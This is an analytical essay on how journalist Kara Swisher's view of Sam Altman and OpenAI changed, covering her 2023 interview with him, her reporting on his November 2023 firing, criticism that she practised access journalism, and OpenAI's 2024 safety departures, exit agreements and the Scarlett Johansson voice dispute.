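# Kara Swisher on Sam Altman and OpenAI: how her assessment has changed

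## How did Swisher know Altman, and what did she think of him before he was fired?

Kara Swisher is an American journalist who has covered the technology industry since the 1990s, and she has known Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, since he was twenty. She began at the *Washington Post*. An editor there moved her from the retail beat to technology because, as she told Avenue Magazine in *KARA SWISHER is Ready to Burn Silicon Valley Down* (2025), nobody else at the paper understood it at all. At the *Wall Street Journal* she covered internet companies that few of her colleagues took seriously, and she later left to go into business with her mentor there, Walt Mossberg. She founded the All Things Digital conference and the news site Recode. She now hosts the interview podcast *On with Kara Swisher* and co-hosts the news podcast *Pivot* with the marketing professor Scott Galloway. Her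 memoir, *Burn Book*, came out in February 2024.

Swisher has been closer to her subjects than most reporters are. Confino's *In a new memoir, veteran tech journalist Kara Swisher takes the industry* (2024) describes how executives began calling her for advice, and how she once urged the head of Yahoo to end its partnership with Google. She says she likes some of the people she covers but insists they are not her friends. In *Kara Swisher is still drawn to tech despite her disappointments*, the NPR host Inskeep asked whether executives sought her opinion to win her over, and she answered that "it's okay to decide who you like and you don't."

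OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab whose mission was to build general-purpose AI for the benefit of all humanity, according to Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024). Its founders included Altman and Elon Musk, who left the board in 2018. A year later OpenAI opened a for-profit arm to raise money, as Prakash recounts in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a 'jerk'* (2023). The nonprofit's board governed this business, and returns to employees and investors were capped, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. Microsoft became a big investor but didn't get a board seat. In November 2022 OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, which made Altman the public face of AI. The nonprofit's board fired him on 17 November 2023 and took him back within five days. Swisher had put most of her opinion of him on the record in March 2023.

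### Loopt and after

Swisher met Altman in 2005, after he had dropped out of Stanford to run Loopt, a location-based social app for mobile phones, and she visited him at the company. She seems not to have remembered Loopt well, since she had to ask him what it had been in a March 2023 episode of On with Kara Swisher. She remembered Altman as very smart and as one of many young founders in Silicon Valley at the time.

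Altman became more interesting to Swisher as his jobs got bigger. From 2014 to 2019 he was president of Y Combinator, which backs and coaches startups, and she thought he had "reinvigorated" it. In 2015 they talked about his claim that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Musk was the first person to talk to her about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people, and she has said Altman was "the second, maybe," though she was not sure of the order. At some point she and Altman also compared political ambitions, when he was thinking of running for governor of California and she was thinking of running for mayor.

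In *Burn Book*, Swisher writes that she had "come to know and like the young entrepreneur," a line that Disconnect's hostile article *Kara Swisher's story about Sam Altman is falling apart* quotes against her. The sentence reaches back to 2005, but she published it three months after the crisis over Altman's firing, and the book's account of a split between AI optimists and "doomers" inside OpenAI concerns the crisis itself. The memoir is therefore weak evidence, on its own, of what she thought earlier. Her podcast is better evidence because her comments there could not have been shaped by hindsight about the firing. Eight months before it, she told her producer, Nayeema Raza, "I really like him," and said she had always enjoyed talking to him, which agrees with the memoir.

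Less flattering accounts of those years came out later. Disconnect cites a *Washington Post* report, from just after the crisis, that Y Combinator had removed Altman in 2019 for putting his own interests ahead of the organisation's. It also cites Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who said that Loopt's managers had twice asked their board to remove him for "deceptive and chaotic behavior." Paul Graham, a Y Combinator co-founder, has denied that it fired him. When Swisher asked Altman in March 2023 why he had moved on from Y Combinator, he said he had become convinced that AGI would happen and would be the most important thing he could work on. Her next question was about the technology. She had known him through both jobs, but the reports had not yet been published, so she could not have asked him about them.

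### The interview of March 2023

Swisher recorded the interview on 21 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4 and on the day Google launched its rival chatbot, Bard. The edited transcript, New York magazine's *Sam Altman on What Makes Him 'Super Nervous' About AI* (2023), shows a friendly conversation with a fair number of hard questions.

Swisher opened the episode with a joke about a nonprofit that was "now very much for profit" and a hundred percent scarier, then said she was not kidding. When Raza asked whether the change shocked her, Swisher said "Not even slightly" and called it a huge opportunity.

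Swisher and Altman discussed Loopt, Y Combinator and GPT-4's tendency to make things up before she turned to OpenAI's secrecy. OpenAI had said that both competition and safety required it. She told him that technology companies always say outsiders wouldn't understand, when the reason is often competition. He asked whether she would like him to release GPT-4's weights, the numbers that make up the model, for anyone to use. "Probably not," she conceded. She then read him Musk's complaint that OpenAI, which began as an open-source counterweight to Google, had become a closed, profit-maximising company effectively controlled by Microsoft. Altman said most of that was untrue. Swisher replied that she agreed most with Musk's criticism that big companies would control AI and leave no room for innovation. When Altman offered OpenAI as evidence to the contrary, she said, "Except Microsoft."

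Swisher's best question was what the ceiling on profits was. Altman said that it kept changing as the company raised money and that it would stay far below what any ordinary technology company could return. When she pressed him, he said he did not know the number off the top of his head, and she let that go. Listeners therefore never learned how much profit investors could take before the charity saw any substantial share, which they would need to know to judge whether the arrangement protected the mission.

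She then asked why OpenAI had turned to profit at all. Altman said that bigger models needed far more money than the founders had expected, and no donor would supply it. He added that in a well-functioning society, this would have been a government project. Swisher agreed at once, and told Raza afterwards that it was the most significant thing he had said. She thought the "big shame" was that the government had given up its role in paying for important research. She blamed Washington for OpenAI's commercial turn more than she blamed Altman, which partly explains her mild reaction to it.

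On other subjects she was more worried:

- She put to him the charge, from the technology critic Tristan Harris, that OpenAI had set off an AI arms race. Altman said he was nervous about the shortcuts other companies seemed to want to take.
- She called advertising the original sin of the internet and asked whether it would pay for ChatGPT. He said OpenAI had bet on subscriptions, but that he was not opposed to ads.
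- She asked who would be liable for a chatbot's advice to a teenager, citing reports that one from Snap had told a 15-year-old how to hide the smell of alcohol. He did not think AI companies should have full immunity.

During their interview, Altman asked Swisher how she thought OpenAI was doing. "I think you're saying the right things," she said. He objected that he had not asked about what they were saying. She replied that when Facebook introduced live video, she had asked about murders and suicides, and people there called her a bummer. When Google's founders wanted control of Yahoo, she had told them she was worried not about them but about whoever would run their company in twenty years. This was a good warning, but she never quite gave a verdict on OpenAI's releases. Near the end she told Altman he sounded "alarmingly like the people I met 25 years ago," some of whom had stayed true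 to their ideals while greed and power had corrupted others.

Swisher complimented Altman in the same few minutes. She said she would never call him boyish ("I think you're adults") and refused to call him a tech bro, because it had become an insult. After he left, Raza asked whether his answers about the model's false statements had satisfied her, and they had. She said she liked that "if he doesn't have an answer, I don't think he's hiding it." Eight months later, the board said it fired him because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Her remark is probably the clearest sign of how much good faith she extended to him, though it doesn't strictly contradict the board's statement, since she was talking about uncertainty over a technology and the board was talking about its own dealings with him. Raza also brought up reports that workers in Africa had earned less than two dollars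 an hour training OpenAI's systems to replace them. Swisher replied that machines were taking over work in every industry, and did not address the pay.

### How she judges technology leaders

Swisher applies a fairly consistent set of standards to the people she covers. She stated them most fully on 7 March 2024, when Altman interviewed her on stage in San Francisco to promote her book *Burn Book*. City Arts & Lectures' *Kara Swisher in the hot seat!* (2024) includes the full transcript.

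Swisher's memoir opens with the line "So it was capitalism after all." She objects to founders claiming they wanted something other than money, not to their wanting it. She told the audience that nobody would believe a banker who said he was there for world peace, yet technology founders said this kind of thing all the time. She told Inskeep that she held them to a higher standard than Wall Street for the same reason, because they had set that standard themselves by promising to make the world a better place.

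Altman asked Swisher whether money had been the problem. She said no, "fundamentally they lied to themselves." In her view, a young reporter wonders what a source is lying to her about, while a more sophisticated one tries to work out what he tells himself every morning to get through the day. Ordinary lies bother Swisher much less than self-deception. Steve Jobs told her on stage that Apple was not working on a phone when it was, and she asked Inskeep why Jobs should have told the truth.

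She also wants leaders to be adults, meaning people who know what they are there to do and can take disagreement. In a 2024 interview with Semafor, her model was Apple's Tim Cook, whom she had disagreed with and never known to take offence. "He's selling phones," she said. The opposite type is the leader with a saviour complex, who in her experience tends to become an autocrat.

Swisher also judges people by a "prick-to-productivity ratio," which is half a joke. She told Avenue Magazine that a person who behaves badly gets "a tiny bit more leeway if they really contribute." Jobs scored 8 for being a prick and 10 for accomplishment, according to the review by Kornbluth (2024), in *Kara Swisher*. Disconnect objects that the ratio lets her ignore how powerful men treat their employees. The objection seems fair to me as far as it goes, because the people who put up with the behaviour are usually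 not the ones given the leeway, and Swisher does the scoring. She would presumably reply that the leeway has limits, since she says no amount of productivity makes up for conduct that does real damage.

She was talking about Musk, the case she has worked through in most detail. She met him at Zip2, an online business directory that she found dull. He won her over later with electric cars and rockets, when other clever people were pitching her digital dry cleaning. "The reason I liked him is because he thought big," she told Confino for *Why Elon Musk and Kara Swisher aren't speaking* (2024). But she also saw a juvenile streak in him, which she put at ten percent of his personality in one telling and seven percent in another.

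Swisher's opinion of Musk then worsened. In a 2020 interview he threatened to walk out when she pressed him about COVID, and told her that he had read all the studies and knew few people would die. She still hoped in 2022 that he would be a good owner for Twitter, a hope that her memoir, *Burn Book*, calls "obviously and completely wrong." They fell out that autumn, when he shared a baseless story about the attack on Paul Pelosi, the husband of the Speaker of the House, and sent Swisher an email calling her an asshole. The Conversation reports that she told him he might be her greatest disappointment in 25 years of covering technology. *Burn Book* calls him "a lost cause" and gives him a prick score that rises from 1 to 12 and then to infinity.

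By then Swisher thought Musk was failing on every count. He had told her that humanity was doomed if Tesla went under, and she concluded that he thought he was the main character in a video game. When he was still resentful about being left out of a White House electric-car event, she advised him to grow up. But she was slow to judge him this harshly, because although she says there had been "flashes" of trouble for years, his big ideas outweighed them for most of that time. Big ideas were also part of what she liked about Altman. In March 2023 she told Raza that Altman had "a bigger mentality" than most founders of his generation.

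On stage a year later, she placed him near the top. She had just praised Reed Hastings of Netflix for knowing that he was making a movie service and not building the United Nations, and she told Altman, "I think you're very good that way." She also credited him with keeping both the dangers and the benefits of AI in view. I discount this a little because he was sitting opposite her and helping to sell her book. But I doubt she was only being polite, given what she had said about him a year earlier when he wasn't there.

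It is harder to see how he earned the grade by her own criteria. In the March 2023 interview, he had told her that AI would elevate humanity and bring material abundance. This was the kind of promise she had learned to distrust, and she had said so to him directly. OpenAI's stated purpose of benefiting all humanity was also much closer to building the United Nations than to selling phones. Her standards allow a leader to lie to reporters, within reason, as long as he does not lie to himself, but they don't address whether he is honest with the people who oversee him, which was the board's later complaint.

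## What did she report when the board fired him, and was she too close to him?

OpenAI's board fired Altman on a Friday afternoon and barely explained why. Swisher had given up beat reporting years earlier, but she spent that weekend on X and Threads, posting what her sources told her, and other outlets soon quoted her. The crisis, which OpenAI staff now call "the blip," lasted less than five days:

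- Friday 17 November 2023: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, asked Altman to join a video call and read him a statement dismissing him. The board told the public only that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications" with it. Microsoft learned of the plan moments beforehand. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned that night.
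- 18 and 19 November: Altman's allies pressed the board to take him back. The talks failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.
- Monday 20 November: Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and any employees who followed him. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to go, in a letter that Murati and Sutskever also signed.
- Tuesday 21 November: The board agreed to reinstate Altman. Sutskever, the AI-policy researcher Helen Toner and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley lost their board seats. Adam D'Angelo, a founder of the website Quora, kept his.

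In its candor statement, the board accused Altman of something serious but gave no examples, and on legal advice it added none afterward. Altman's side talked much more, so anyone covering that weekend was going to hear more from his camp than from the directors. In a long *New Yorker* investigation of Altman published in April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz describe how he set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his San Francisco house, while investors, lawyers and a crisis-communications specialist worked on the case for his return.

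### What she posted

On the Friday night, Swisher reported a "misalignment" between the people pursuing profit at OpenAI and those loyal to its nonprofit purpose. Slashdot's *What Exactly Happened At OpenAI?*, a digest from the next day, quotes several of her posts. Her sources told her that Altman's commercial direction and the speed of development had put him at odds with people who wanted more caution. She included an opinion from each camp. Someone "on the Sam side" called the firing a coup, while someone else thought it was the right move.

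She also reported that Sutskever was central to what happened. Her sources called OpenAI's developer day on 6 November, where Altman gave the keynote and promoted consumer-style products, an "inflection moment" at which he pushed "too far, too fast." She expected more senior people to leave and predicted that Altman would "have a new company up by Monday."

She was right about Sutskever. According to Farrow and Marantz, he and like-minded colleagues had compiled about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents, and he sent the resulting memos to three other directors as disappearing messages. But he had more support than her posts implied. Murati had given him material, and Toner and McCauley thought the memos confirmed what they already believed.

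She was right about the departures too. Three researchers loyal to Altman resigned on the Friday, Jakub Pachocki (the director of research), Szymon Sidor and Aleksander Madry. Madry ran the team that evaluated the risks of AI, so his exit fits badly with a story of cautious people against commercial ones. The new company never appeared, but by Monday Microsoft had offered Altman a job and promised room for his staff, so her guess wasn't far off.

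The developer day now looks like a weaker explanation. The directors had been discussing Altman privately for weeks before Sutskever sent the memos, so an event eleven days before the firing probably came too late to be the turning point, though it may have hardened opinions.

On the Saturday after the firing, Altman joked online that if he started "going off," the board should pursue him for the full value of his shares. Swisher replied that she believed he had almost none. She was right that he had no significant direct holding, but he did own the OpenAI Startup Fund, an investment fund carrying the company's name. Toner later said he had not told the board. This was one of the directors' grievances, though Swisher apparently did not know that when she replied.

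### Reporting and advocacy

On the first night, Swisher called the firing a "badly managed coup de Sam." The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes a harsher post in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*: "A clod of a board stays consistent to its cloddery." Marcus says she blocked him on X for defending the directors.

The technology critic Paris Marx, writing in Disconnect, says that Swisher also went on CNN, called the board "incompetent" and argued that its members should resign so Altman could return. Marx adds that when people described Altman as "manipulative and headstrong," Swisher answered that he sounded like a typical Silicon Valley chief executive. Marx and Marcus are both hostile to Swisher, but the CNN remarks are consistent with her own posts.

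She had good grounds for saying the board handled the firing badly. It surprised its largest investor, went through two interim chief executives in three days and then reversed itself. At a staff meeting on the day of the firing, someone asked Sutskever whether backroom removals were a good way to govern such an important company, and even he agreed that there was "not an ideal element to it." He also rejected the word "coup" and said the board had been doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission.

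But Swisher conflated whether the directors were clumsy with whether they had a good reason. Almost nobody outside the company knew that weekend what was behind the candor statement. She could have just said that the board owed the public an explanation. Calling for the directors to go made sense only if she assumed that the explanation would be weak.

### "You're just a company"

Swisher gave her fullest account of the crisis on 7 March 2024, at a San Francisco event to promote *Burn Book*. Altman himself interviewed her, as a favour to her, less than four months after his return. She later released the conversation on her podcast as *How did Kara Scoop OpenAI, and More on Burn Book*.

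Altman began by asking how she had known so much. According to the City Arts & Lectures transcript, she said that "pretty much everybody" had been calling her, and that rumours had drawn her in. Some were about Altman's personal life, and she thought they were anti-gay. She checked the rumours, found they were untrue, and started posting corrections because she no longer had a daily outlet. She admitted she had also enjoyed finding out that she could still do it. Some of her scoops began as guesses. She knew the people involved well enough to work out what each was probably doing, and then she followed up.

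When Altman asked what she had made of the situation, she called it "a very typical, common power struggle" around a company that was doing extremely well. She said the board had once been balanced but had become too small, and the people left in charge "had a certain point of view and had decided to take power." She accepted that people who wanted to slow AI down really did disagree with people who wanted to speed it up. But the idea that civilisation had been at stake irritated her, and she told him, "I'm sorry, you're just a company."

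Her best evidence for this was a plea from someone on the side opposed to Altman, who told her during the crisis that humanity was doomed if she didn't help stop him. She pointed out that this was the plot of *The Terminator*. Altman wanted to know which board member had said it, but she refused to tell him and advised him to move on: "You won. Be generous with your win." She was equally harsh about the other extreme, calling the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for technological optimism terrible.

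She explained Musk's departure from OpenAI in much the same way that evening. She said he had wanted full control, failed to get it, stamped his feet and left. Swisher told the audience that good reporters look for patterns, and in thirty years of covering founders and boards she had seen many fights over who would run a successful company. That experience helped her get scoops, but it also made it easy to treat Altman's firing as another such fight before the board's reasons were public.

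### What came out later

Parts of the power-struggle account are well supported. Three directors had left in 2023 and were not replaced, and four of the remaining six removed Altman. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, also concluded in November 2023 that the crisis resulted from long-running dysfunction on the board.

The days after the firing were a power struggle. The investment firm Thrive paused a deal that would have let many employees cash out millions of dollars in shares, and suggested it would proceed only if Altman returned. Altman demanded that the directors who had moved against him resign. He texted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, a proposal for a new board of three, one of whom would also handle the investigation into Altman. One person told Farrow and Marantz that Altman had warned Murati that his allies were "finding bad things" to damage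 her reputation, though Altman doesn't recall this. On stage, Swisher had talked about the board taking power, but most of these moves for control came from Altman's side.

Her account is much weaker on why the directors fired him. The nonprofit's board already had the authority to dismiss the chief executive, so they did not need to take power. None of the four took his job, and three of them lost their seats.

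On 8 March 2024, the day after the stage conversation, OpenAI published a summary of an outside investigation into the firing. The departing directors had insisted on the investigation as a condition of leaving, and the law firm WilmerHale carried it out. OpenAI said the firm had found a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman. It said that worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not caused the firing. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its authority, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

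This supports Swisher's view that the directors had not been fighting over humanity's future, but it contradicts what her sources had told her on the first night about speed and caution. A breakdown in trust is also fairly close to what the candor statement alleged. The summary is weak evidence either way, however. Farrow says in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth* that the investigators gave their findings only in oral briefings. The public got a short press release from the company, whose new directors had joined after close conversations with Altman.

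Toner gave the board's side in May 2024, on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. In the passages that Marcus transcribed, she says Altman had spent years withholding information from the board, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and in some cases "outright lying." She offered these examples:

- The directors learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter.
- Altman gave them inaccurate information, more than once, about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked.
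- After Toner published a research paper he disliked, he lied to other directors in order to push her off the board.

She added that two executives had told the board about lying, manipulation and a toxic atmosphere. The directors acted fast and in secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he found out.

Toner was a party to the dispute and lost her board seat in it, so her word alone would not settle much. But Farrow and Marantz have since read Sutskever's memos, which he wrote before the firing. The memo about Altman opens with a list of patterns in his behaviour, and the first item is "Lying." Altman attributes the criticism to his having been too eager to avoid conflict, especially early in his career. The memos don't prove every allegation in them, but they do show that the candor statement summarised a complaint the directors already had rather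 than an excuse they found afterwards.

Calling OpenAI "just a company" also leaves out how it was set up. Investors and employees may well have behaved as they would at any other hot startup, but the board, unlike other boards, had a duty to put the safety of humanity ahead of the company's success and even its survival.

Swisher should have been quick to see this, because lack of accountability is one of the main themes of *Burn Book*. Later that evening she recalled telling Mark Zuckerberg that he could hardly call Facebook a community when his shares meant nobody could fire him. Altman joked that he should have learned that lesson, and she agreed that he could be fired, "and you were." OpenAI had the check on its founder that she had found missing at Facebook, yet when the directors used it, she wanted them to resign. She might reasonably answer that four people on a shrunken board make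 a poor check, but that is an argument for a better board and doesn't show that this one was wrong about Altman.

### Was it access journalism?

Marx's article in Disconnect, published just after Toner's interview, makes the fullest case that Swisher had practised access journalism, meaning reporting that depends on good relations with powerful sources and may be less critical to keep those sources. Marx had criticised her before. In April 2024 The Nation (2024) carried a podcast in which Marx and the writer Edward Ongweso Jr. sarcastically gave her memoir five out of five.

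Marx starts from the undisputed facts that Swisher liked Altman and that he helped promote her book, and grants that she had been open about liking him. Marcus argues that she should have declared the friendship and stayed out of the story. That seems too strict for a commentator who was useful because she knew the people involved. The book event is harder to defend. A journalist who covers a chief executive's firing, argues for his return and then has him on stage to help sell her book has a conflict of interest, even if she is open about it.

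Marx also accuses her of spreading Altman's version, in which his rivals carried out a coup for no legitimate reason. The accusation is unfair to her first posts, which quoted both camps and described a real disagreement over the company's direction, but it fits her later commentary, in which she treated the board's statement about Altman's candor as cover for factional politics.

Marx is right that Swisher played down the allegations about Altman's conduct, although she can't be blamed for leaving out reports that had not yet appeared. The day after his reinstatement, the *Washington Post* reported that the board had worried about his trying to remove checks on his power, and about "subtle manipulation" that set people against each other. The paper later reported a claim that he had been "psychologically abusive." These reports were about three months old when she spoke with Altman in March,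 yet she still described the firing to him as just a power struggle. After Toner spoke out in May, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew Swisher had not responded.

The most serious accusation is that she was "a central conduit" for Altman's campaign. Marx offered little direct evidence for it in 2024, but Farrow and Marantz have since supplied some. They report that Airbnb co-founder Brian Chesky, who sometimes spent hours a day advising Altman, stayed in touch with Swisher and relayed criticism of the board to her.

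Her remarks on stage contain a partial defence. She said she had talked to nearly everyone except Altman, who promised to call her back soon and then didn't. He replied that he thought he had called once it was settled. This defence is weaker than it seemed at the time, because Altman hardly needed to call her if Chesky was already doing so. She also told the audience that Chesky was "a great guy" with "great character." Although naming him as a source would have broken a confidence, she could have left out the compliment.

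Still, the *New Yorker* mentions this contact in only one sentence and doesn't report what she did with the criticism Chesky passed on. Reporters often take calls from interested parties, and the *Terminator* story shows that she was hearing from Altman's opponents too. The evidence establishes that his camp thought she was worth briefing, but not that she repeated what they told her without checking it.

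The technology writer Karl Bode, in *Whoops, The Tech Press Mythologized Another Unethical Asshole*, goes further than Marx and writes that Altman used access journalism "as cover" to regain his job and fire the entire board. Bode is wrong that the entire board was fired, since D'Angelo kept his seat. He also overstates journalists' influence, because the staff's threat to leave, Microsoft's offer and Thrive's money put far more pressure on the directors than anything Swisher posted.

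In April 2026 the journalist Eric Newcomer interviewed Swisher on the Newcomer podcast, and one chapter of the interview is titled "Was Kara Too Close to Sam Altman?" The title of a later chapter, "The OpenAI Board Got Out of Whack," closely matches what she had said on stage two years before. So she had probably not changed her mind about the directors, even though she was calling Altman a pleaser by then.

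Marx is least convincing on Swisher's motives. Marx thinks she defends powerful men as long as they give her access and turns on them when they stop. But she had left the beat where she needed that access most, and she said on stage in March 2024 that Zuckerberg no longer called her and that she didn't want him to. That evening she pressed Altman about a report that he was raising seven trillion dollars, until he conceded that "it'll be expensive," and she told the audience that he would end up paying copyright holders. A simpler explanation is that she had liked Altman for years and trusted him, so she found it easy to believe that the board had no case.

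## What did she make of the safety departures and the Johansson dispute in 2024?

In May 2024, six months after Altman got his job back, both leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team left. The company had set up the team the previous July to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May, according to Metz's *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2024). His co-lead, Jan Leike, resigned straight afterwards. Three days later, Leike wrote on X that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Bloomberg reported that day that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into other research, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) recount in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over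 AI safety*.

Lawfare also quotes Leike saying that the Superalignment team had lately been "struggling for compute," although OpenAI had publicly promised it 20 percent of the company's computing power. Other safety researchers had already left, including Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Leopold Aschenbrenner, the last of whom OpenAI reportedly fired for leaking (Fortune, 2024).

People who left OpenAI could not easily say why. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that month that the company's exit agreement barred former employees from ever criticising it, or even admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign stood to lose equity they had already earned. Altman apologised in a post that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, and added, "i did not know this was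 happening and i should have." Days later Vox obtained documents containing the equity threat, and Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that Altman and other senior executives had signed them. The signatures make his ignorance harder to believe, but they don't prove that he lied, because executives sign many documents they haven't read closely.

Swisher brought up the agreements on 24 May, in the Pivot episode *Scarlett vs. OpenAI, Nvidia's Numbers, and Guest Julia Angwin*. She called them "the worst story" of a bad week for OpenAI and described the terms as "stringent and somewhat greedy." She told listeners about the new documents, said that Altman had signed on to the terms, and asked Galloway what the company should do about damage control. She didn't ask whether Altman had told the truth about what he knew, although the documents raised that question and the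 board had fired him over his candor six months earlier. She treated the affair as a harsh contract that OpenAI had sensibly withdrawn.

### The open letter

On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, and six of the thirteen stayed anonymous, according to Time. They listed risks from deeper inequality to human extinction, and said confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

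Swisher and Galloway discussed the letter three days later, in Pivot's *AI Antitrust Investigations, Nvidia Stock Split, and OpenAI Whistleblowers*. Swisher sympathised with part of it, saying OpenAI's safety people had lost out in a "run for the money." She also said, wrongly, that they had all "got laid off essentially"; Sutskever and Leike had resigned, and OpenAI moved the rest of their team elsewhere. She was sarcastic about the company's new safety committee because Altman sat on it. She thought disappointment was bound to follow at a company that had "started as one thing" and "become another." She recalled that many early Google employees had also believed they were there to help the world.

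She had less patience with the signers' alarm. The night before, she had been on stage at Stanford with several women who pioneered AI research, one of them ninety years old. She much preferred their approach, which was to discuss the problems and benefits and work out some guardrails, and she said she would put them all on OpenAI's board. Her own focus was on the money, which she saw as "right in the middle" between those who thought AI would kill everyone and those who thought it would cure cancer.

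Galloway was harsher. He called it "cute and stupid and ineffective" for former employees to complain once the company had paid them, and said he looked for a reckless race for dominance in an investment. He said that if they were serious, they should work for a regulator or a senator. Swisher agreed with this last point and had told several worried people to "go work for government" and help write sensible laws. She said that anyone who expected these companies not to chase money must have grown up outside America.

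Her advice fits her older complaint that Washington had given up its role in AI, but it doesn't address the letter signers' wish to be free to describe what they had seen. Taking a government job would not by itself release them from the agreements they had signed. Swisher had told listeners a few minutes earlier that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and that hardly any law yet applied to AI. The regulators she wanted would have needed the information that the agreements kept from them.

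In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, Casey Newton made the better criticism that the signers said very little about what safe development would look like. The only specific allegation he found in the *New York Times* article accompanying the letter was that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. But Newton recognized that the confidentiality terms might explain the missing detail, and he supported the signers' right to speak.

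### The interview with Murati

The following week, Swisher interviewed Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, before an audience in Washington. She released the conversation on 13 June as On with Kara Swisher's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati on ScarJo Controversy, Sam Altman & Disinfo Fears* (2024). Swisher disclosed that OpenAI had recently signed a licensing deal with Vox Media, which distributes her podcasts, but said that she owned her show and that the deal did not include it.

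Swisher told Murati that OpenAI had been "a mixed marriage" from the start, between people who wanted to help humanity and people who really liked a trillion dollars. She guessed that Murati was somewhere in between. She then made fun of the open letter, paraphrasing it as "we can't tell you what oh no is but you'll all die." The joke is good but slightly unfair, since the signers were complaining that they couldn't tell. She then asked whether employees shouldn't be able to voice their concerns.

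Murati said that debate was very important and that OpenAI had talked openly about misinformation since GPT-2, one of its early models. She attributed the anxiety to how fast the technology had advanced. None of this explained the agreements, so Swisher asked again why OpenAI needed so much secrecy and stricter terms than other companies had. But she raised Leike's criticism in the same question, and Murati responded only to the criticism.

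Murati replied that Superalignment had been one of several safety teams, not the one in charge of safety, as Swisher had just described it. She denied that OpenAI put products first. When Swisher asked why former colleagues would say so, Murati told her to ask them, then argued that people were wrong to think of safety and capability as separate. She had worked in the aerospace and car industries, where safety is an established engineering discipline and nobody debates what it means, and she wanted AI to become more like that. Swisher pointed out that Altman had warned Congress about AI and signed a statement about the risk of extinction while his company kept releasing products, which led many people to conclude that it just wanted the money. Murati called this "overly cynical" and said "all you need to see is the track record."

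She was right about the team's role, but the track record doesn't address Leike's concern. His job was to prepare for systems that did not exist yet, and releasing chatbots without disaster is little evidence that OpenAI was ready for them. Swisher could have asked how much of the promised 20 percent the team ever received, which would have been much harder to answer with general assurances.

Swisher got further with Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, on training data. In March, Murati had told the *Wall Street Journal* that she did not know whether OpenAI had used YouTube videos to train Sora, its video generator. "Shouldn't you know?" Swisher asked. Murati conceded that she had handled the question badly but declined to name the sources, saying they were a trade secret that helped OpenAI stay competitive. This was more or less what Swisher had told Altman in 2023, when she said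 that competition was often the real reason for this kind of secrecy.

Swisher was gentler on the matters closest to Altman's honesty. She said she would not go into the vested equity because "I think you've apologized and corrected that," although three weeks earlier it had been the worst story of the week. She asked what Murati had told the old board about Altman before it fired him. Murati said that the people running OpenAI had disagreements and worked through them, and that Altman was a visionary. Swisher accepted this and moved on to how Murati pushed back against him day to day. Swisher could not have known that Murati had supplied material for Sutskever's memos, but she never mentioned that Toner had gone public only weeks before.

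### Scarlett Johansson's voice

The dispute with Scarlett Johansson got far more public attention than any of this. Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024):

- May 2023: A casting agency put out a call for voice actors and received more than 400 submissions within a week. OpenAI chose five voices, one of which it named Sky, and recorded them in June and July.
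- September 2023: On the 11th, Altman talked to Johansson about becoming a sixth voice. She declined a week later. OpenAI launched the other five on the 25th.
- 10 May 2024: Altman asked Johansson's team whether she would reconsider.
- 13 May: OpenAI demonstrated its new model, GPT-4o, speaking as Sky. Altman posted one word on X, "her," the title of a 2013 film in which a lonely man falls in love with an AI that Johansson voices.
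- 19 May: OpenAI withdrew Sky, after Johansson's lawyers had written to ask how the company created it.
- 20 May: Johansson made the dispute public.

In her statement, quoted in Fortune (2024), Johansson said she was "shocked, angered and in disbelief" that Altman would pursue a voice so "eerily similar" to her own. Altman answered that a different actress had voiced Sky and that OpenAI had never intended the voice to resemble Johansson's.

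The available evidence mostly supports Altman on the casting. The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn't copy Scarlett Johansson's voice for ChatGPT, records show*, which drew on documents, recordings and interviews with people involved, found that OpenAI had hired the actress months before Altman first approached Johansson. The actress's agent said the company never mentioned Johansson or the film to her, and in brief test recordings her natural voice sounded identical to Sky. An OpenAI manager said that Murati alone had made the decisions, while Altman was away on a world tour for much of the casting. OpenAI supplied some of the documents, so they may be selective, but the agent and the casting directors did not work for the company.

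On *Pivot* on 24 May, Swisher said she believed the Post's account, partly because its reporter, Nitasha Tiku, had often criticized technology companies. She played clips of Sky and of Johansson in the film and thought they sounded a lot alike, though Galloway disagreed. She concluded that OpenAI had run a proper casting process under Murati and that Altman had gone around it. "His behavior is the problem here," she said, and she called him "boneheaded" for being the only person who had linked Sky to the film.

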